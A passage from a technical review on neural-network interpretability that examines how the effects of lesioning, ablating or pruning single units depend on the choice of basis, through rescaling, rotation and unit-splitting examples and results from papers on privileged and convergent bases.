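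Even when a lesion has the same effect in two equivalent networks, a rule for choosing which units to lesion can select different ones in each. This happens in pruning, which makes a network smaller by permanently removing parts of it. Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache (2025), in *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks*, remove the neurons whose activations vary least. They add the contribution of each removed neuron's average activation to the next layer's bias, so pruning a neuron is a permanent mean ablation.

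They justify the method by noting that replacing hᵢ with its average produces an expected squared error in hᵢ equal to its variance. The method works well in practice. After Berisha and colleagues removed 55% of the feed-forward neurons of the image classifier DeiT-Base, its accuracy fell from 81.73% to 57.58%, and ten epochs of further training raised it to 80.67%. But the outgoing weights multiply the error in hᵢ before it reaches the next layer, and the variance does not include those weights. Scaling a ReLU neuron up by 10 and its outgoing weights down by 10 multiplies its variance by 100 but leaves its contribution to the next layer unchanged.

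Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, tested how much this matters in two kinds of trained image classifier, a small convolutional network with 256 units in its last hidden layer and a deeper one, ResNet-56, with 64. Asiaee multiplied each of these units by its own random factor between 0.01 and 100, drawn evenly on a logarithmic scale, and divided its outgoing weights by the same factor. This changed the output scores (logits) by less than 10⁻⁵, which is rounding error. Asiaee then used each selection method to choose half of the units to keep, once in the original network and once in the rescaled one. The experiment was repeated with ten draws of the random factors, using five trained copies of the small network and three of the ResNet.

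The test measures agreement between the two choices with the Jaccard index, the number of units in both kept sets divided by the number in at least one of them. Two random halves of a layer share about a quarter of its units and together cover about three quarters, so their expected index is about 1/3.

| Method for choosing units | Small network, factors 0.01–100 | Small network, factors 0.1–10 | ResNet-56, factors 0.01–100 | ResNet-56, factors 0.1–10 |
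|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation variance | 0.346 | 0.371 | 0.374 | 0.389 |
| Weight magnitude | 0.359 | 0.378 | 0.352 | 0.361 |
| Logit distortion | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Random selection gave an agreement of 0.333 on the small network and 0.356 on the ResNet. At the wider range of factors, variance-based pruning therefore selected the same units in both networks of a pair about as often as expected by chance, even though the two networks gave the same outputs. Logit distortion selected the same units every time.

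The logit-distortion score of a unit is Var(a)·‖w‖², where a is its activation and w is its column of outgoing weights. Rescaling multiplies the variance by s² and divides the squared length of w by s², so the product stays the same:

Var(sa)·‖w/s‖² = s²Var(a)·‖w‖²/s² = Var(a)·‖w‖²

In the last hidden layer, the score also equals the mean squared change in the logits after mean ablation. Replacing the activation a with its average ā changes the logits by (ā − a)w. The squared length of this change is (a − ā)²‖w‖², which averages to Var(a)·‖w‖² over the data.

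In earlier layers, the same formula measures a change in the next layer's preactivations. Rescaling the unit itself still does not change its score, but rescaling the neurons in the next layer multiplies the entries of w by different factors, which can change the order of the scores. Asiaee's proof covers only rescalings of the scored layer, and the experiment avoided the problem by scoring the layer that feeds the logits.

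The rescaling factors in this experiment were much more extreme than training is likely to produce, and without them the two methods gave similar results. Asiaee compared the methods with a test that replaces randomly chosen activations in both the original and the pruned network with their values on another input, then checks whether the two networks still choose the same class. With half of the small network's units kept and no rescaling, the networks agreed in 67.5% of cases after logit-distortion pruning and 66.6% after variance-based pruning, a difference that was not statistically reliable. With the extreme rescaling, agreement was 13.1 percentage points higher after logit-distortion pruning. Variance-based pruning, which depends on scale, did little harm to the networks as trained, but its ranking of units still has no fixed relation to the networks' function.

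Milder rescalings can also change a pruning decision. Kim examined methods that rank attention heads by the size of the loss gradient with respect to their query and key weights. Multiplying a head's queries by c and dividing its keys by c preserves the model's function, but divides the query gradient by c and multiplies the key gradient by c. Balancing the paired weights in eight public models took factors of only 0.837 to 1.077, yet rankings and pruning choices changed even under the mildest rescalings that Kim tried. In the largest of these tests, 22 heads were removed from each of two equivalent versions of a sentiment classifier, and four of the 22 differed. The pruned models had accuracies of 94.84% and 50.92%. When Kim ranked heads by the effect of ablating them, the same heads were chosen in both versions.

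Pruning individual weights by magnitude is scale-dependent for the same reason. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) proposes a pruning criterion based on each weight together with the rest of the network, and reports that pruning this way matches the accuracy of magnitude pruning in ResNet image classifiers.

### Which changes preserve the set of unit lesions

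Among invertible changes of coordinates, only those that reorder or rescale units, or do both, leave a layer with the same set of zero ablations. More precisely, every unit lesion in B corresponds to a unit lesion in A if and only if M is a monomial matrix.

To prove this, suppose that lesioning unit i of B corresponds to lesioning unit j of A. The formula then requires

dᵢrᵢᵀ = eⱼeⱼᵀ

The matrix on the right has a 1 in row j, column j, and zeros everywhere else. The entry of the left-hand matrix in row a, column b is the product of entry a of dᵢ and entry b of rᵢ. Entry j of dᵢ times entry j of rᵢ must therefore be 1, so neither is zero. Every other entry of rᵢ must be zero, because its product with entry j of dᵢ is zero. Row i of M therefore has exactly one nonzero entry. If this holds for every unit of B, every row of M has exactly one nonzero entry, and these entries lie in different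 columns because M is invertible, so M is monomial.

Conversely, suppose M is monomial and row i has its nonzero entry, s, in column j. Then rᵢ = seⱼ and dᵢ = eⱼ/s, so dᵢrᵢᵀ = eⱼeⱼᵀ. Lesioning unit i of B therefore has the same effect as lesioning unit j of A.

In the theorem, two lesions count as the same only if they give the same result for every possible activation vector. Lesions that differ in this sense can still have the same effect on a particular network's output, for instance if the outgoing weights of the units involved are all zero.

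Kim makes the same distinction for low-rank adapters, which fine-tune a large model by adding the product of two thin matrices to one of its weight matrices. A monomial change relabels and rescales the components of this product. Other invertible changes mix the components, so "component 3" refers to something else afterwards.

A nonlinear elementwise activation function allows only monomial matrices when the symmetry must hold for all preactivations. With a fixed number of neurons, such a symmetry can therefore only change which neuron has which zero-ablation effect. Linear layers, attention values and the residual stream also allow changes that are not monomial, and these can change the effects of unit lesions themselves.

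### A rotation that makes a localised network look distributed

The inverse of a rotation R is its transpose, so rᵢ and dᵢ are the same vector of length one. Lesioning B's unit i removes the component of A's activations along rᵢ, a direction that is generally not one of A's axes.

A linear network copies two inputs to two outputs, y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂. The inputs are independent, with mean zero and variances 9 and 1. In network A, every weight matrix is the identity, so unit 1 holds x₁ and unit 2 holds x₂. Lesioning unit 1 sets y₁ to zero and leaves y₂ intact, so the mean squared errors on the two outputs are (9, 0). Lesioning unit 2 gives errors of (0, 1), so the two lesions show a clean double dissociation.

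Network B has the same function, but its hidden coordinates are turned by 45 degrees. Its units hold

(x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₂ − x₁)/√2

and its outgoing weights turn the coordinates back. Unit 1 has outgoing weights of 1/√2 to both outputs, so it contributes (x₁ + x₂)/2 to each. Lesioning it removes this amount from both outputs. The mean squared error on each is the variance of (x₁ + x₂)/2, which is (9 + 1)/4 = 2.5. Unit 2 contributes −(x₂ − x₁)/2 to the first output and (x₂ − x₁)/2 to the second, and both quantities also have a variance of 2.5. Each lesion therefore costs (2.5, 2.5).

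A researcher who lesioned the units of A would report that the network is localised, with a separate unit for each output. Lesioning the units of B would suggest that the network is distributed, with both units mattering equally to both outputs. Mean ablation would give the same results as zero ablation, since the units' average activations are all zero.

Most of the damage to B's second output, y₂, comes from x₁, which has no influence on y₂ in the intact network because the two units' contributions of x₁ cancel. Removing unit 1 leaves −x₁/2 in y₂, which accounts for 2.25 of the 2.5.

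Other angles give intermediate results. If B's first unit holds x₁cos θ + x₂sin θ, its activation has variance 9cos²θ + sin²θ. The lesion divides this variance between the two outputs in the proportions cos²θ and sin²θ.

| Angle of rotation | Cost of lesioning unit 1 (y₁, y₂) | Cost of lesioning unit 2 (y₁, y₂) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 9, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 30° | 5.25, 1.75 | 0.75, 2.25 |
| 45° | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |
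| 60° | 0.75, 2.25 | 5.25, 1.75 |
| 90° | 0, 1 | 9, 0 |

At 30 degrees, the units appear partly specialised, with lesions to unit 1 mainly affecting the first output and lesions to unit 2 mainly affecting the second. At 90 degrees, each unit again affects only one output, but the units have swapped roles. The four lesion effects add up to 10 at every angle because a rotation preserves the total variance and, in this network, the outgoing weights do not stretch any direction. The angle changes only how that total is divided between units and outputs.

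The way lesions combine also depends on the basis. Lesioning both units sets both outputs to zero, which increases their errors by (9, 1) at every angle. In A, this equals the sum of the increases from the two separate lesions. In B, the separate increases add up to (5, 5), so the double lesion increases the first output's error by more than the sum and the second's by less. The second output's error even increases less than it does after either lesion alone, by 1 instead of 2.5, because removing the remaining unit also removes the uncancelled part of x₁. A researcher who lesioned only B might conclude that one unit interferes with the other, but no interference appears in A.

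*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of evidence to study large models. It ablates the neurons most important to tasks in one domain and compares the drop in accuracy within that domain to the drop in others. To check its method, it repeats the comparison on the language model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with three replacement values: the neuron's activation on an alternative input, its average activation, and zero. This check changes the replacement value but keeps the same coordinates. The example above does not apply directly, because the activation function rules out an exact rotation of those neurons. However, an equivalent network could still distribute one neuron's contribution over several neurons.

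### Splitting one unit into several

The function y = 2ReLU(x) needs only one hidden neuron, with an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 2. Lesioning it reduces the output to zero. Two neurons can compute the same function if both have an incoming weight of 1 and their outgoing weights add up to 2. The outgoing weights could be 1 and 1, or 2 + k and −k for any number k.

Both copies always have the activation ReLU(x), so lesioning one of them removes ReLU(x) times its outgoing weight. On the input x = 1, the outputs are:

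| Outgoing weights | Intact output | Output without the first neuron | Output without the second neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | no second neuron |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 0 (k = 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 and −3 (k = 3) | 2 | −3 | 5 |
| 100 and −98 (k = 98) | 2 | −98 | 100 |

An even split halves the effect of a unit lesion and quarters its squared error. With n equal copies, each lesion removes only one nth of the output, so no single neuron appears important even though the network depends entirely on the group. Increasing k makes the effect of a lesion larger. With k = 98, lesioning either neuron produces an error about fifty times the intact output, although the intact pair still computes the same simple function.

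A ReLU layer has no exact rotational symmetry that holds for all preactivations, but its units can still be split. The theorem about monomial matrices applies only when both layers have the same number of units, and splitting changes that number.

Lesioning one of two neurons that cancel each other can cause errors on inputs where the original neuron was inactive. For example, we can add two neurons that each compute ReLU(−x), with outgoing weights m and −m, so that their contributions sum to zero. Lesioning the first changes the output by −m·ReLU(−x). This error occurs only when x is negative, where the output should be zero. Its size depends on m, which can take any value without changing the function the intact network computes.

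Rescaling a neuron does not change the score Var(a)·‖w‖², but splitting it into copies does. If ReLU(x) has variance V on some dataset, a single neuron with outgoing weight 2 scores 4V. Two equal copies with outgoing weights of 1 score V each, and copies with outgoing weights of 100 and −98 score 10,000V and 9,604V. Adding up the scores does not solve the problem, because the equal copies total 2V, while mean-ablating both changes their combined output by a mean square of 4V.

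Asiaee shows that for squared changes in the logits, the scores of several removed units add up exactly when their outgoing weight vectors are perpendicular. Copies of one unit have parallel outgoing weights, so they violate this condition as strongly as possible. Asiaee also found substantial interactions between units in the small convolutional network. For random groups of 32 units, the share of a curvature matrix that describes these interactions averaged 0.849 on a scale from 0 to 1.

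Standard training does not always determine how copies of a neuron divide its contribution. Şimşek and colleagues prove that if the loss gradient of a narrow network is zero, the gradient is still zero after each neuron is replaced with copies whose outgoing weights sum to the original's. Gradient descent would therefore leave any such split unchanged.

Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, narrows the choice of k. A ReLU neuron with an incoming weight u and an outgoing weight v can be rescaled until u² + v² reaches its minimum of 2|uv|. For the two copies above, the smallest possible penalty is therefore proportional to 2|2 + k| + 2|k|, which equals 4 for every k between −2 and 0 and is larger otherwise. Weight decay thus discourages the large, cancelling weights that make lesion effects enormous. But the smallest penalty is the same whether one neuron makes the whole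 contribution, each makes half, or they divide it unevenly.

Networks trained to imitate other networks often contain such copies. Martinelli and colleagues found that "student" networks four times as wide as the network they imitated could reliably reach a loss near zero. They trained several students and looked for incoming weights that recurred across them, which let them recover the original neurons with less than 10% too many units in a layer. These weights identified what the original neurons computed, but the effect of lesioning one neuron in a student would still depend on how many copies that student had and how the outgoing weights were divided among them.

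## When the units of a layer form a privileged basis

Researchers who lesion single units often assume that the units form a privileged basis. That term has at least five senses, and papers differ on what sets the units' axes apart from other directions.

| Sense | The unit axes are privileged if |
|---|---|
| Architectural | the surrounding weights cannot absorb a change to other axes, apart from reordering and rescaling |
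| Statistical | activations have a different distribution along the unit axes than along other directions |
| Semantic | units are easier to interpret than random directions |
| Causal | changing a few units is enough to control a behaviour |
| Convergent | separate training runs arrive at the same axes, up to order and scale |

A layer can have a privileged basis in one sense but not in another. When the hidden axes of the linear network that adds its two inputs are turned by 45 degrees, the output is √2 times unit 1. Setting unit 1 therefore sets the output, so the axes are privileged in the causal sense, but not in the architectural sense, because the next weight matrix can compensate for any rotation.

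In a ReLU layer with random, untrained incoming weights, the units form a privileged basis in some senses but not others. The next layer generally cannot compensate for a rotation of the preactivations by changing its weights. The axes are also statistically special, since each unit is exactly zero on many inputs and most other directions are not. But the basis is not privileged in the semantic sense, because each unit responds to an arbitrary mixture of inputs, or in the convergent sense, because another random draw gives different units. A unit can also be easy to interpret but have no causal role. If a unit is active exactly when a photograph contains a cat, but its outgoing weights are zero, lesioning it does not change the network's output.

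Training can fix axes that the architecture leaves free. Talukder, Chlenski and Pe'er (2026), in *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning*, study a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few hidden coordinates and then reconstructs it. The usual loss, the reconstruction error, stays the same however we rotate the hidden coordinates. Their alternative adds up the errors from reconstructing the input with the first coordinate alone, the first two, the first three, and so on.

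Suppose the data have two independent coordinates with variances 9 and 1. Two hidden coordinates can reconstruct them perfectly in any basis. If only the first hidden coordinate is available, the error is 1 when it lies along the direction with variance 9, 5 when it lies at 45 degrees, and 9 when it lies along the other direction. A loss that adds the error from the first coordinate alone to the error from both is therefore lowest when the first coordinate lies along the direction with variance 9. Talukder and colleagues prove that if the decoder's columns are perpendicular and of length one, and no two directions have equal variance, the summed loss determines the basis except for the signs of the coordinates. If the loss includes only some of the prefixes, such as the first 2, 4 and 8 coordinates, it also leaves rotations undetermined within each block (coordinates 1–2, 3–4 and 5–8).

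The axes in this example are convergent without being architecturally privileged, and they depend on the objective. In the same work, replacing reconstruction with an objective that separates classes changed the best axes to those that separate the classes most strongly. The transformer's residual stream may be another case of convergence without architectural privilege. Its weights can absorb rotations, but *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that a privileged basis emerges in practice and attributes this to the Adam optimiser.

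de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, separate the convergent sense from the semantic one. To test whether axes recur across networks, a researcher needs only the networks. To test whether an axis has interpretable content, the researcher also needs an outside measure of meaning, such as ratings of how pleasant a word is. Many units in language models respond to several unrelated features, and some researchers take this as evidence that the axes are arbitrary. de Varda and colleagues object that such a unit may still favour certain information more than a random mixture of units would.

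### The argument from elementwise nonlinearities

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, gives the standard argument for treating neurons as a privileged basis. ReLU and similar functions act separately on each axis, so the axes matter to the computation. Written out in full, with the conclusion that a unit lesion needs, the argument has five steps:

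1. The activation function acts on each preactivation separately.
2. Because the function is nonlinear, the condition σ(Az) = φ(A)σ(z) holds for every z only if A is monomial.
3. So if we rotate the preactivations, no choice of outgoing weights restores the network's function.
4. So all networks with the same function have the same neurons, up to order and scale.
5. So each neuron is a meaningful part of the computation.

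Step 1 describes the architecture, and step 2 is the theorem of Godfrey and colleagues. Step 3 does not follow from step 2 alone, because the theorem requires the equation to hold for all preactivations and any outgoing weights, while a particular network has only some preactivations and one set of outgoing weights. Step 4 also assumes that the number of neurons is fixed and that none is redundant, since splitting a neuron changes the list of neurons but not the function.

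Step 5 does not follow from steps 1 to 4, because they concern the architectural sense of "privileged" and step 5 concerns the semantic or causal sense. The untrained ReLU layer satisfies steps 1 and 2 as well as a trained one, but nobody would expect its neurons to be meaningful. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes more cautiously that a single neuron can represent a concept in a privileged basis.

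### A ReLU layer that passes a signal in any basis

For every number t,

ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t

If t is positive, the first term is t and the second is zero. If t is negative, the first term is zero and subtracting the second gives t. Now take any rotation R and apply the identity to each coordinate of Rx. The result is Rx, and multiplying by Rᵀ turns it back into x:

x = Rᵀ[ReLU(Rx) − ReLU(−Rx)]

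If x has n coordinates, a layer with 2n ReLU neurons can compute the right-hand side. The neurons' incoming weights are the rows of R and −R, and their outgoing weights are the columns of Rᵀ and −Rᵀ. The network copies its input to its output whatever R is, but what each neuron responds to depends on R.

The effects of lesions differ too. With two inputs there are four neurons, and on the input (4, 2) they behave as follows.

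| | No rotation | 45-degree rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Activations of the four neurons | 4, 2, 0, 0 | 4.24, 0, 0, 1.41 |
| Intact output | (4, 2) | (4, 2) |
| Output without neuron 1 | (0, 2) | (1, −1) |

Lesioning neuron 1 removes only the first output in the network without the rotation, but changes both outputs in the network with it. For the input (−4, −2), the lesion doesn't change the output of either network, because neuron 3 carries the signal when the signal's sign is reversed. Lesioning neurons 1 and 3 together removes one direction from the signal on every input, as a unit lesion does in a linear network.

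Both networks have four ReLU neurons, so this counterexample to step 4 does not depend on changing the layer's width. It is compatible with the theorem about monomial matrices for two reasons. First, the four preactivations always come in opposite pairs, so they fill only a plane in the four-dimensional preactivation space. Second, the outgoing weights use only the difference between the two neurons' outputs in each pair, so the bends of the two ReLUs cancel.

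If the next layer adds the outputs of the two neurons in each pair instead of subtracting them, the basis can no longer be chosen freely, because ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t) is the absolute value of t, which is nonlinear. On the input (4, 2), the sum over all four neurons is 6 without the rotation and about 5.66 with it, so the rotation changes the function. A ReLU layer can therefore use any basis for a signal that it passes on linearly, but not for one that it transforms nonlinearly. The same layer may do both, with some neurons in cancelling pairs and others computing something nonlinear.

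Weight decay does not favour any particular R in this construction. Each row of R and each column of Rᵀ has length one, so the squared weights add up to 4n for every R. A penalty on the weights' absolute values would favour neurons that each read a single input, because a vector of length one has the smallest sum of absolute values when all but one of its entries are zero.

### Rotating the activations after the nonlinearity

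The next layer can always undo a rotation applied after the activation function, but generally not one applied before it. If the activations h become Rh, replacing the outgoing weights W₂ with W₂Rᵀ cancels the rotation. This works for any activation function and doesn't contradict the argument from elementwise nonlinearities, which concerns rotations before the activation function. In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) note that some researchers compare networks with measures that ignore rotations because the next weight matrix can absorb them. Khosla and Williams object that ReLU acts along particular axes. Both points are correct, since the objection applies to rotations before ReLU.

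To produce Rh, the rotated version also needs an extra step, multiplying by R after σ. An ordinary layer applies a weight matrix and then σ, and each output of σ depends on one preactivation. After the multiplication by R, each new coordinate generally depends on all the preactivations. The new coordinates are units but not neurons. We could avoid the extra step by merging R into the outgoing weights, but then the network would no longer compute Rh.

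Whether a basis is privileged in the architectural sense therefore depends on which networks we compare. This rotation is available if we allow an extra linear step, but not if every hidden vector has to be the direct output of an elementwise nonlinearity. In either case, lesioning a coordinate of Rh is a well-defined experiment on the original network, since it removes the component of h along one direction.

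The distribution of activations may also show which axes are the original ones. ReLU activations are never negative, so in a layer with two neurons they all lie in the upper right quarter of the plane. Suppose two inputs produce the activations (4, 0) and (0, 2). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes these to (2.83, −2.83) and (1.41, 1.41), so one coordinate is now negative. The only orthogonal changes of axes that keep every coordinate of both points non-negative are the identity and the one that swaps the neurons. A researcher who had only the rotated activations could therefore find the original axes by looking for axes that make every coordinate non-negative.

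### Activation functions with no preferred axes

Nonlinearity alone does not privilege a basis. Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, proposes activation functions that change the length of a vector but not its direction:

f(x) = σ(‖x‖) x̂

Here ‖x‖ is the length of x, and x̂ is the vector of length one in the direction of x. A rotation does not change lengths, so f(Rx) = Rf(x) for every rotation R. The weights can therefore absorb a rotation applied either before or after the activation function.

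For example, let σ be tanh and x = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The isotropic function multiplies x by tanh(1), about 0.76. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, either before or after applying the function, we get (0.75, 0.11). With elementwise tanh, we get (0.76, 0.14) if we turn the axes first and (0.85, 0.09) if we turn them afterwards.

Bird uses this freedom to simplify networks. The singular value decomposition factors any weight matrix W₂ into a rotation, a diagonal matrix and another rotation. If the network has isotropic activation functions on both sides of W₂, we can merge the two rotations into the neighbouring weights. Only the diagonal matrix remains, so each unit after W₂ receives input from just one unit before it. Doing this to alternate layers of a deep network removes close to half of its parameters without changing its function. Removing a unit whose diagonal entry is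 small then changes the function only slightly.

Bird concludes that neurons are a by-product of the activation function's symmetry. Elementwise functions allow permutations of the units and so produce individual neurons, while isotropic functions allow every rotation and do not. So a network with isotropic activation functions can be strongly nonlinear, yet the results of lesioning its units depend on the choice of basis as much as they do in a linear network. The reason to lesion single neurons in an ordinary network is therefore that its nonlinearity acts on one unit at a time.

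### Retraining after a rotation

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested whether further training could compensate for a rotation. They used a small convolutional network that classified photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset with 92% accuracy. They multiplied the first layer's preactivations by a random rotation, froze that layer, and retrained all the later layers on the same data. Then they rotated and froze the second layer, retrained the rest, and so on through the network.

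The later layers could not recover. The error rose substantially, and more so with each additional layer. Replacing the same layers with random, untrained ones did similar damage. Rotating and freezing a single layer also caused a substantial loss, which was larger for deeper layers.

This rotation comes before the activation function, so it immediately changes the network's output. It also changes which differences between inputs ReLU discards. For example, ReLU turns the preactivations (3, −1) and (3, −2) into the same activations, (3, 0). After a 45-degree turn of the axes, ReLU gives about (1.41, 0) and (0.71, 0) instead, so the difference reaches later layers. Other pairs of inputs that used to produce different activations now produce the same ones. The experiment therefore does not compare two equivalent networks.

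The experiment tests whether the trained preactivations are better suited to the axes along which ReLU acts than to random axes. In this network they clearly were. But this does not mean that the network could have learned the task only in its original basis. Initial weights usually come from a distribution with no preferred direction in the space of neurons, so a rotated set is as likely as the original. A network that starts from rotated weights can adjust all its layers during training, whereas the rotated layers in this experiment stayed frozen.

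Brown and colleagues conclude that the basis matters but that no single basis is necessary for high accuracy. They draw the second conclusion from comparing separately trained networks.

### Whether separate training runs find the same axes

Brown and colleagues compared two networks by pairing each unit in a layer of one with a unit in the other, choosing the pairs to maximize the average correlation between their activations. If the two layers were copies with their units in a different order, this average would be 1. The networks were versions of ResNet-20, an image classifier, up to 32 times as wide as the original. The average correlation stayed nearly constant and far from 1 as width increased. Except in the narrowest networks, it was lower between two trained networks than between two untrained ones.

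Earlier studies had suggested that wide networks converge, because reordering the units of one network to match another and then averaging their weights produces a better network when the two are wide. Brown and colleagues found that averaging also works better at greater widths without any reordering. Even averaging a trained network with a random one does less harm when the networks are wider. They attribute much of the improvement to wide networks' tolerance of noise rather than to a closer match between units.

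When a new network started with the frozen first two blocks of a trained network, the axes of its remaining layers matched those of the trained network much more closely. This held for two kinds of image classifier, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer. The axes of later layers therefore depend partly on the axes of earlier layers.

Khosla and Williams compared networks using soft matching, a method that also works when the networks have different numbers of units. Each of the Nₓ units in one network has a weight of 1/Nₓ, and each of the N_y units in the other has a weight of 1/N_y. A unit can divide its weight among several partners in the other network, but every unit's weight must be fully assigned. The similarity score is the highest weighted average correlation that any such assignment achieves.

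A simpler method, which would match each unit with its most similar partner and allow partners to be reused, favours wide networks. Khosla and Williams describe two three-unit networks, X and Y, that have nothing in common, and a six-unit network Z that contains the units of both. X and Y each match Z perfectly under the simpler method, but each has a similarity of 0.5 to Z under soft matching, because half of Z's units have no good match in the smaller network.

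Soft matching is also sensitive to unit splitting. Suppose one network has two uncorrelated units, a and b, and an equivalent network has two copies of a and one of b. Unit a has half the weight in the first network, but its two copies have two thirds of the weight in the second, so some of the weight of b in the first network must be matched to a copy of a. The score is 5/6, although both networks have the same two axes.

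To test whether the axes are special, Khosla and Williams rotated one network's axes in small steps from the original basis to a random one and measured the similarity to the other network at each step. The score fell gradually as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers and in every comparison they made: between ResNet-20 networks with different random starting weights, between ResNet-20 and VGG16, and between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They conclude that separate networks arrive at similar but not identical axes.

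These results are compatible with those of Brown and colleagues, because a match can be far from perfect and still be better than the match in a random basis. Brown and colleagues compared the match between trained networks with a perfect match and with the match between untrained networks. Khosla and Williams compared it with the match after rotating the same activations, which preserves all distances between the activation vectors and changes only the axes. The rotation test is more informative about axes, because a trained and an untrained network differ in much more than their axes.

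de Varda and colleagues carried out a rotation test on 12 language models. They presented 627 sentences and matched each unit of one model with the most similar unit of another, then measured the correlation on sentences that they had not used for the matching. Averaged over pairs of models, the correlation was 0.27 in the original basis and 0.25 after a random rotation. The drop is small, but it occurred in all 12 pairs. Two copies of the same model with different random starting weights had a higher correlation, 0.30, but the rotation reduced it by about the same amount. The authors also searched for the rotation that gave the best match, and the original axes fell well short of it. They call the axes "partially canonical".

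They found the same pattern when they matched units with brain activity in people reading the same sentences. The best match for each small volume of brain tissue was weak, with an average correlation of 0.065 in one experiment and 0.071 in another. A random rotation lowered these values by about 17% and 27%. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* that axes are also consistent between individuals' brains and between brains and networks trained on sights or sounds. They argue that these axes have practical advantages, such as requiring fewer active neurons.

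Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested whether privileged axes help a network perform its task. They trained 180 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with an additional loss that pushed one layer either towards or away from the axes of a reference network. At every layer, the networks pushed towards the reference were more accurate, and the gap was larger in deeper layers. However, the additional loss used soft matching, which depends on the overall arrangement of the activations as well as on the axes. Pushing a network away from the reference may therefore have removed useful information from the layer, regardless of the basis. A comparison that held the arrangement fixed and changed only the axes would distinguish between the two explanations.

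### Contravariance Theory

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) try to explain why separate networks arrive at the same axes. The name refers to the informal principle that a network of a given size has fewer ways to solve a harder task, so two networks that solve it are likely to be more similar.

The preactivations z of networks A and B can agree in two ways. In weak alignment, an affine map, which multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant vector, converts A's preactivations into B's on every input of the task. The map must be injective, meaning that it never sends two different vectors to the same vector. A rotation is such a map, so weakly aligned networks can have entirely different axes. In strong alignment, each axis of A has its own partner in B, whose preactivation is the same up to a nonzero factor.

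The theory concerns "used" axes. In a ReLU layer, an axis is used if the neuron's preactivation is positive for some of the task's inputs and negative for others, and the neuron's outgoing weights are not all zero. Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty for a layer by m, the smallest number of used axes with which a network of the given design can reach a given loss.

Their Theorem 1 assumes that A and B are exactly weakly aligned at two adjacent layers and that the relevant axes in the earlier layer are used. It then follows that every used axis of A has a distinct partner in B. If A has d units in that layer and reaches the given loss, the fraction of its axes with partners is at least

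m/d

For example, if the layer has 100 neurons and the task requires using at least 60 axes, at least 60% of network A's axes have a partner in network B. If the task requires all 100, the two networks are strongly aligned at that layer.

The proof relies on the kink in ReLU. A neuron with outgoing weights (1, 2) contributes nothing to the next layer when its preactivation is negative. When its preactivation is positive, each increase of 1 adds (1, 2) to the next layer's preactivations. The slope of its contribution therefore jumps by (1, 2) where the preactivation crosses zero. An affine map with matrix T changes this jump to T(1, 2) but does not move it. Because the map is injective, T(1, 2) cannot be zero, so the kink survives. A map that is not injective could erase it. For example, the map from (x, y) to 2x − y sends (1, 2) to zero.

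Since an affine map converts A's next layer into B's, the two networks must have kinks at the same inputs. Each used neuron of A produces a kink where its preactivation is zero, so some neuron of B must have zero preactivation at the same inputs. The two preactivations are affine functions with the same zeros, so they are proportional, which is strong alignment. If B's axes were turned by 45 degrees relative to A's, its kinks would lie along different lines and no affine map could make the next layers agree.

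Unlike the theorem about monomial matrices, this result needs agreement only on the task's inputs and allows the two networks to have different widths. It derives the convergent sense of a privileged basis from the architectural one, but only by assuming that the networks already agree up to an affine map at two layers. A further theorem, on "zippering", weakens this assumption. If two networks have no redundant units in the relevant layers and are weakly aligned at the last of them, they are also strongly aligned at the earlier ones, except for a set of parameter values with zero volume. The paper leaves to future work whether real networks and brains lack redundant units, and whether training avoids the exceptional parameter values.

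The cancelling pairs described above show that Theorem 1 would be false if the main text's short definition of a used axis were the whole condition. Two of the networks that copy their inputs with different rotations R are weakly aligned at both layers, because their preactivations are related by an injective affine map and their outputs are identical. Every axis also counts as used under the short definition, because each neuron has inputs on both sides of zero and nonzero outgoing weights. But the axes of the two networks do not match.

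The appendix to *Contravariance Theory* excludes this case with an additional condition: each counted neuron must have a kink at some inputs where no other counted neuron does. The two neurons of a cancelling pair have their kinks at exactly the same inputs, so they cannot both count. The appendix also shows how to merge them. If their outgoing weights are v and u, then

v·ReLU(t) + u·ReLU(−t) = (v + u)·ReLU(t) − ut

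When u = −v, the ReLU term disappears and only the linear term vt remains. After merging, the network that copies its inputs has no used axes. The task needs none, so m is 0 and the bound m/d does not guarantee any alignment. Yamins and Nayebi discuss opposite pairs as one way a network can do something simple in a complicated way. The counterexample is consistent with the full theorem, which does not cover neurons in such pairs. But these neurons are still present in the network, and lesioning one of them can change the output a good deal.

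The theorem's bound is also hard to apply to real networks. Separately trained networks are only approximately weakly aligned, so the authors prove a second version of the bound that subtracts a term for the mismatch. They do not calculate the value of a constant in that term, and they do not measure m for any trained network. They suggest that m/d is often moderate or high, since larger models continue to reach lower losses, and propose estimating it by narrowing layers or by lesioning and pruning units.

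For a fixed task, the guarantee also weakens as a network gets wider, because d increases and m does not. The results of Brown and colleagues on wide networks therefore neither contradict nor support the theory. In transformers, the theory applies to feed-forward neurons and, under further conditions, to whole attention heads, but not to the coordinates of the residual stream.

Even complete strong alignment would not guarantee that unit lesions have the same effects in both networks. Yamins and Nayebi count an axis once, no matter how many neurons share it, so one network may have a single neuron where the other has several copies. Lesioning one copy can have a much smaller or larger effect than lesioning the single neuron.

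## Experiments that compare units with other directions

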